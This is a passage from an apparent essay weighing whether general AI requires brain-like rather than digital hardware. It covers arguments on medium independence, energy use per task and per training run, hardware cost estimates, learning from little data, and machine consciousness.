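Chirimuuta gives the example of a person who signals by moving one arm. Each signal carries one bit if the arm can only be up or down, but five bits if an observer can distinguish 32 angles. Brains also seem to use their materials efficiently. Much of their signalling consists of chemical reactions that use little energy and act over short distances. They use electrical spikes, which take more energy, where a signal has to travel far or arrive at a precise time.

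The third premise concerns the energy needed to keep a computation separate from the material that carries it out. In an earlier commentary, *The case against medium independence* (2024), Chirimuuta gives the example of computer fans. Temperature has no role in a digital calculation, so a computer has to use energy to keep it from interfering. A brain needs less of this separation if it can use most of its physical properties.

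But a system can use a material efficiently without its function depending on that material. Chirimuuta accepts that most analog computers are practically medium-independent. One old type calculates with a rotating metal disc, and a rigid plastic disc would work just as well. The fourth step therefore depends on how many of the brain's physical properties are needed for its abilities. Evolution also kept some signals separate from their surroundings. A spike either occurs or doesn't, despite small variations in voltage, and Chirimuuta agrees that brains have to prevent electrical interference and unwanted chemical reactions.

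The evidence on how much chemistry matters is mixed. Chirimuuta points out that learning in the brain depends on chemical processes that artificial networks leave out, and that these networks learn at very different rates from animals. But she also cites a 2018 study in which a greatly simplified model of part of the visual cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a detailed one.

An intelligent program might not need to simulate every molecule in the brain, even if a full brain simulation did. As Byrnes points out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), a laptop can multiply two numbers vastly faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. Another example is the Super Nintendo game console, which ran at about 3 megahertz. Ordinary 25-megahertz computers could imitate it well enough to play its games, but a programmer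 who wanted a perfect imitation struggled to make it run at full speed on a 3,000-megahertz computer.

Chirimuuta doesn't calculate the resources a digital imitation of the brain would need, and proposes that other researchers do so. Her argument therefore gives good reason to expect a digital copy to be less efficient than a brain, but doesn't show that it would need more resources than we could supply. Her conclusion also covers only human-like AGI, by which she means a machine that has the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's algorithms. She allows that artificial networks may already have an alien form of intelligence. An AI that did most human work in its own way would meet OpenAI's definition of AGI without contradicting her conclusion.

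### Piccinini and Drayson on medium independence

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini argues that the brain's computations are medium-independent because all computations are. A mousetrap needs rigid parts because it has to hold a mouse, but a computation has no such physical requirement. As evidence, Piccinini cites electrical spikes, which he considers medium-independent, and artificial networks that successfully model the visual system. He and Neal Anderson replied to Chirimuuta's 2024 commentary that medium independence applies to analog as well as digital computation, and that philosophers therefore haven't simply borrowed the idea from digital computers.

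Zoe Drayson thinks critics have misunderstood the claim that computation is substrate-independent. She accepts that the physical properties of nerve tissue affect how it processes information. But computing, in her view, means carrying out a formal procedure, which isn't tied to any particular material.

Chirimuuta replies that a scientist can describe the brain with a formal model by leaving out details, but this doesn't prove that the brain itself carries out a formal procedure. Even if it does, Chirimuuta adds, the claim means little in practice if the only alternative to a brain would be "a data centre the size of Asia".

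The two sides are largely answering different questions. If Piccinini and Drayson are right, no law of computation prevents silicon from doing what neurons do. That is a good reply to the claim that digital intelligence is impossible, but an engineer couldn't use it to work out how big the machine would have to be.

### Comparing a brain with a data centre

Energy use is the most popular evidence that digital AI is on the wrong track. *artificial intelligence extrapolation* (2024), a physics blog post, contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the tens to hundreds of megawatts that AI systems use. It compares today's AI to the epicycles of ancient astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles until Newton found a simpler theory. The analogy doesn't favour new hardware, because Newton's theory was an improvement even for astronomers who kept using pen and paper.

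Chirimuuta quotes a similar comparison, between a brain at 17 watts and a computing cluster at 2 megawatts. The source describes the difference as up to six orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 118,000, which is closer to five. More importantly, the cluster can do many jobs at once. If it served 100,000 people at the same time, it would use 20 watts per person.

Energy per task is a fairer measure than power. If a person takes eight hours to write a report, their brain uses 160 watt-hours and their whole body about 800. A computer drawing 10 kilowatts would use 167 watt-hours if it wrote an equally good report in one minute, and 10,000 if it took an hour. The comparison therefore depends as much on speed and quality as on power.

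Training also takes energy. A 20-watt brain uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours over 30 years. If training a model takes 10 gigawatt-hours, as in the earlier example about mortal machines, it uses as much energy as about 1,900 brains do in that time. But developers can copy the trained model, and if they run 10,000 copies, each copy's share is 1 megawatt-hour, less than a fifth of what one brain uses. These totals leave out the evolution that shaped the brain's ability to learn, as well as the failed experiments and chip manufacturing behind the digital model.

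Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience, has made one of the most detailed cases that the brain is close to the physical limits of energy efficiency. Cannell estimated that 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 brain-sized agents on about 1 megawatt, or 1 kilowatt per agent, which is about 50 times what a brain uses. The agents would all have to be copies of one mind, because Cannell estimated that a GPU has about a thousandth of the brain's memory, so all 1,000 GPUs would be needed to hold the single set of weights that the copies share.

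Critics replied that energy would hardly matter to whoever built the first AGI. One argued that AI aims to do intellectual work as well as people can, not to match the brain's energy use, just as aviation never aimed to match the efficiency of birds. The same critic believed energy made up less than 10% of the cost of computing. By Cannell's own figures, electricity and cooling for one agent would cost about $2,000 a year. That is 10% of the roughly $20,000 it would cost to rent the hardware at business prices, but 40% of the roughly $5,000 it would cost on the cheapest market.

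Suppose a GPU costs $30,000, lasts five years and draws 1 kilowatt the whole time, including cooling. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $4,400, or 13% of the total. A brain-like chip that did the same work with a tenth of the energy would save about $3,900, so it would be a worse buy if it cost $4,000 more than the GPU. Energy efficiency matters more to a company that can't get enough electricity at any reasonable price, because the same power supply could run ten times as many of the brain-like chips.

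Cannell and the critics disagreed less than they first thought, since both expected the first AGI to run on GPUs and considered lack of knowledge the main obstacle. Cannell expected the push towards brain-like chips to come later, when ordinary designs stopped becoming more efficient and companies with better hardware could run more or faster minds for the same money. This argument suggests that brain-like hardware will eventually be better, but that AGI doesn't have to wait for it.

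Byrnes thinks the hardware requirements are much lower. He allows one arithmetic operation for each of the 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals that pass through the brain's synapses every second, for a total of at most 10¹⁴ operations per second. He also estimates that the brain, despite having about 100 trillion synapses, has learned no more than about 100 billion bits of information that can't be compressed further. Those bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, would fit on the graphics card of a high-end 2023 gaming computer. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one such computer could run an AGI as capable as John von Neumann at human speed. The card draws about 450 watts, roughly 22 times as much as a brain.

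Both estimates are informed guesses, because they assume algorithms that nobody had written. But neither implies a data centre anywhere near the size of Asia. Digital AGI would be unaffordable only if both estimates were too low by a very large factor, perhaps because they count synaptic signals and leave out the chemistry that Chirimuuta thinks is essential.

### What digital systems had done by late 2026

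Working systems offer a more direct test of some of these arguments. Aaronson reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had proved VP ≠ VNP, settling a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The models ran on ordinary digital chips, so whatever creativity the proofs required didn't depend on living cells or analog circuits.

The proofs don't quite refute Dyson. He could reply that large models run on networks of machines, which he exempts, or that they don't think as people do. The first reply would be hard to defend, because developers can make a large model's training and inference deterministic, as DeepSeek did. The second changes the subject from what machines can do to which processes count as thinking.

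Heninger's position is easier to test because it includes a list of things people do that would be particularly hard for AI. One is a kind of creativity that adds new options instead of recombining old ones. The proofs are evidence on this, though it is hard to say whether a new proof adds options or recombines old ones. Another item is responding well to completely new situations. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 are evidence here, since its score was almost perfect once it could keep its reasoning between requests. A third item is choosing one's own final goals, which Heninger doubts people would want a powerful AI to do.

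These achievements also weaken the claim that digital intelligence must be unaffordable, since two companies could afford to produce research-level mathematics. But mathematics suits computers unusually well, because software can check a proof and the work requires no body. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against inferring broad ability from excellent performance on one type of task. It also warns against ruling out general intelligence because of isolated failures, since even a system with outstanding general intelligence might sometimes fail at something that looks obvious to people.

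### Robustness, learning from little data, and energy

Supporters of brain-like hardware can still argue that it would be better because it would be more robust. They point to the odd failures of current AI systems, whose abilities are often less even than a person's. Someone who can prove a difficult theorem can usually also cope with a messy kitchen or a badly worded request. Brains also keep working while individual cells die. But nobody has shown that either kind of robustness comes from the brain's material. People learn by acting in a physical world for many years, and an AI with more of that experience might fail less often, whatever its hardware.

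The brain's ability to learn from little data is a stronger argument for a brain-like substrate. As Hinton points out, the largest language models learn from far more examples than a person could meet in a lifetime. Cultured neurons also did somewhat better than a small digital program given the same amount of practice. If the brain's advantage comes from its learning algorithm, programmers could copy the algorithm onto digital chips once they understood it. If it comes from thousands of chemical reactions at every synapse, as Chirimuuta's argument implies, a digital copy of those reactions might be too slow to use.

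Researchers could test whether general intelligence needs a brain-like substrate by building a chip that uses the physics of its material to learn from very few examples, then trying to reproduce the result in software. If the software could match the chip with reasonable computing resources, the material wouldn't be essential. So far, no brain-like chip has learned a broad range of human skills from as little data as a person needs, so researchers can't yet make the comparison at that scale.

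The energy argument is most convincing for machines that carry their own power supply. If a robot used no energy to move, a 1 kilowatt-hour battery could run a 1-kilowatt computer for one hour or a 20-watt computer for 50 hours. The robot could instead send its data to a distant digital computer, but it would then need a reliable connection and would react more slowly. Analog arithmetic might make the battery last longer, provided that it still saves energy in a complete machine. An efficient chip could be very useful in robots even if general intelligence doesn't depend on it.

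### Intelligence and consciousness

Part of the disagreement comes from treating intelligence and consciousness as one thing. Most definitions of AGI use "intelligence" to mean what a system can do, which people can test with tasks. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Either might exist without the other, as in a machine that proves theorems but feels nothing. Chirimuuta's definition of human-like AGI includes both, so someone who doubts that machines can be conscious could accept her conclusion and still expect digital machines to outperform people at most work.

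Johannes Kleiner and Tim Ludwig argued in 2023 that AI running on digital chips can't be conscious if consciousness affects how a system's physical state changes over time. By this they mean that a conscious system behaves differently from what its physics would otherwise produce. Engineers design and test processors to follow the intended computation and suppress any deviation from it, whatever the cause, so they would also suppress deviations caused by consciousness. Many philosophers would reject the assumption that consciousness causes such deviations. If consciousness is itself a kind of computation, for example, it would influence behaviour through the computation and wouldn't need to cause deviations from it. The argument also doesn't show that an analog chip or a culture of neurons would be conscious, only that its design doesn't rule out such effects. Nor does it set a limit on intelligence,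 because a chip that follows its program exactly can produce the same results, such as a mathematical proof, whether or not it is conscious.
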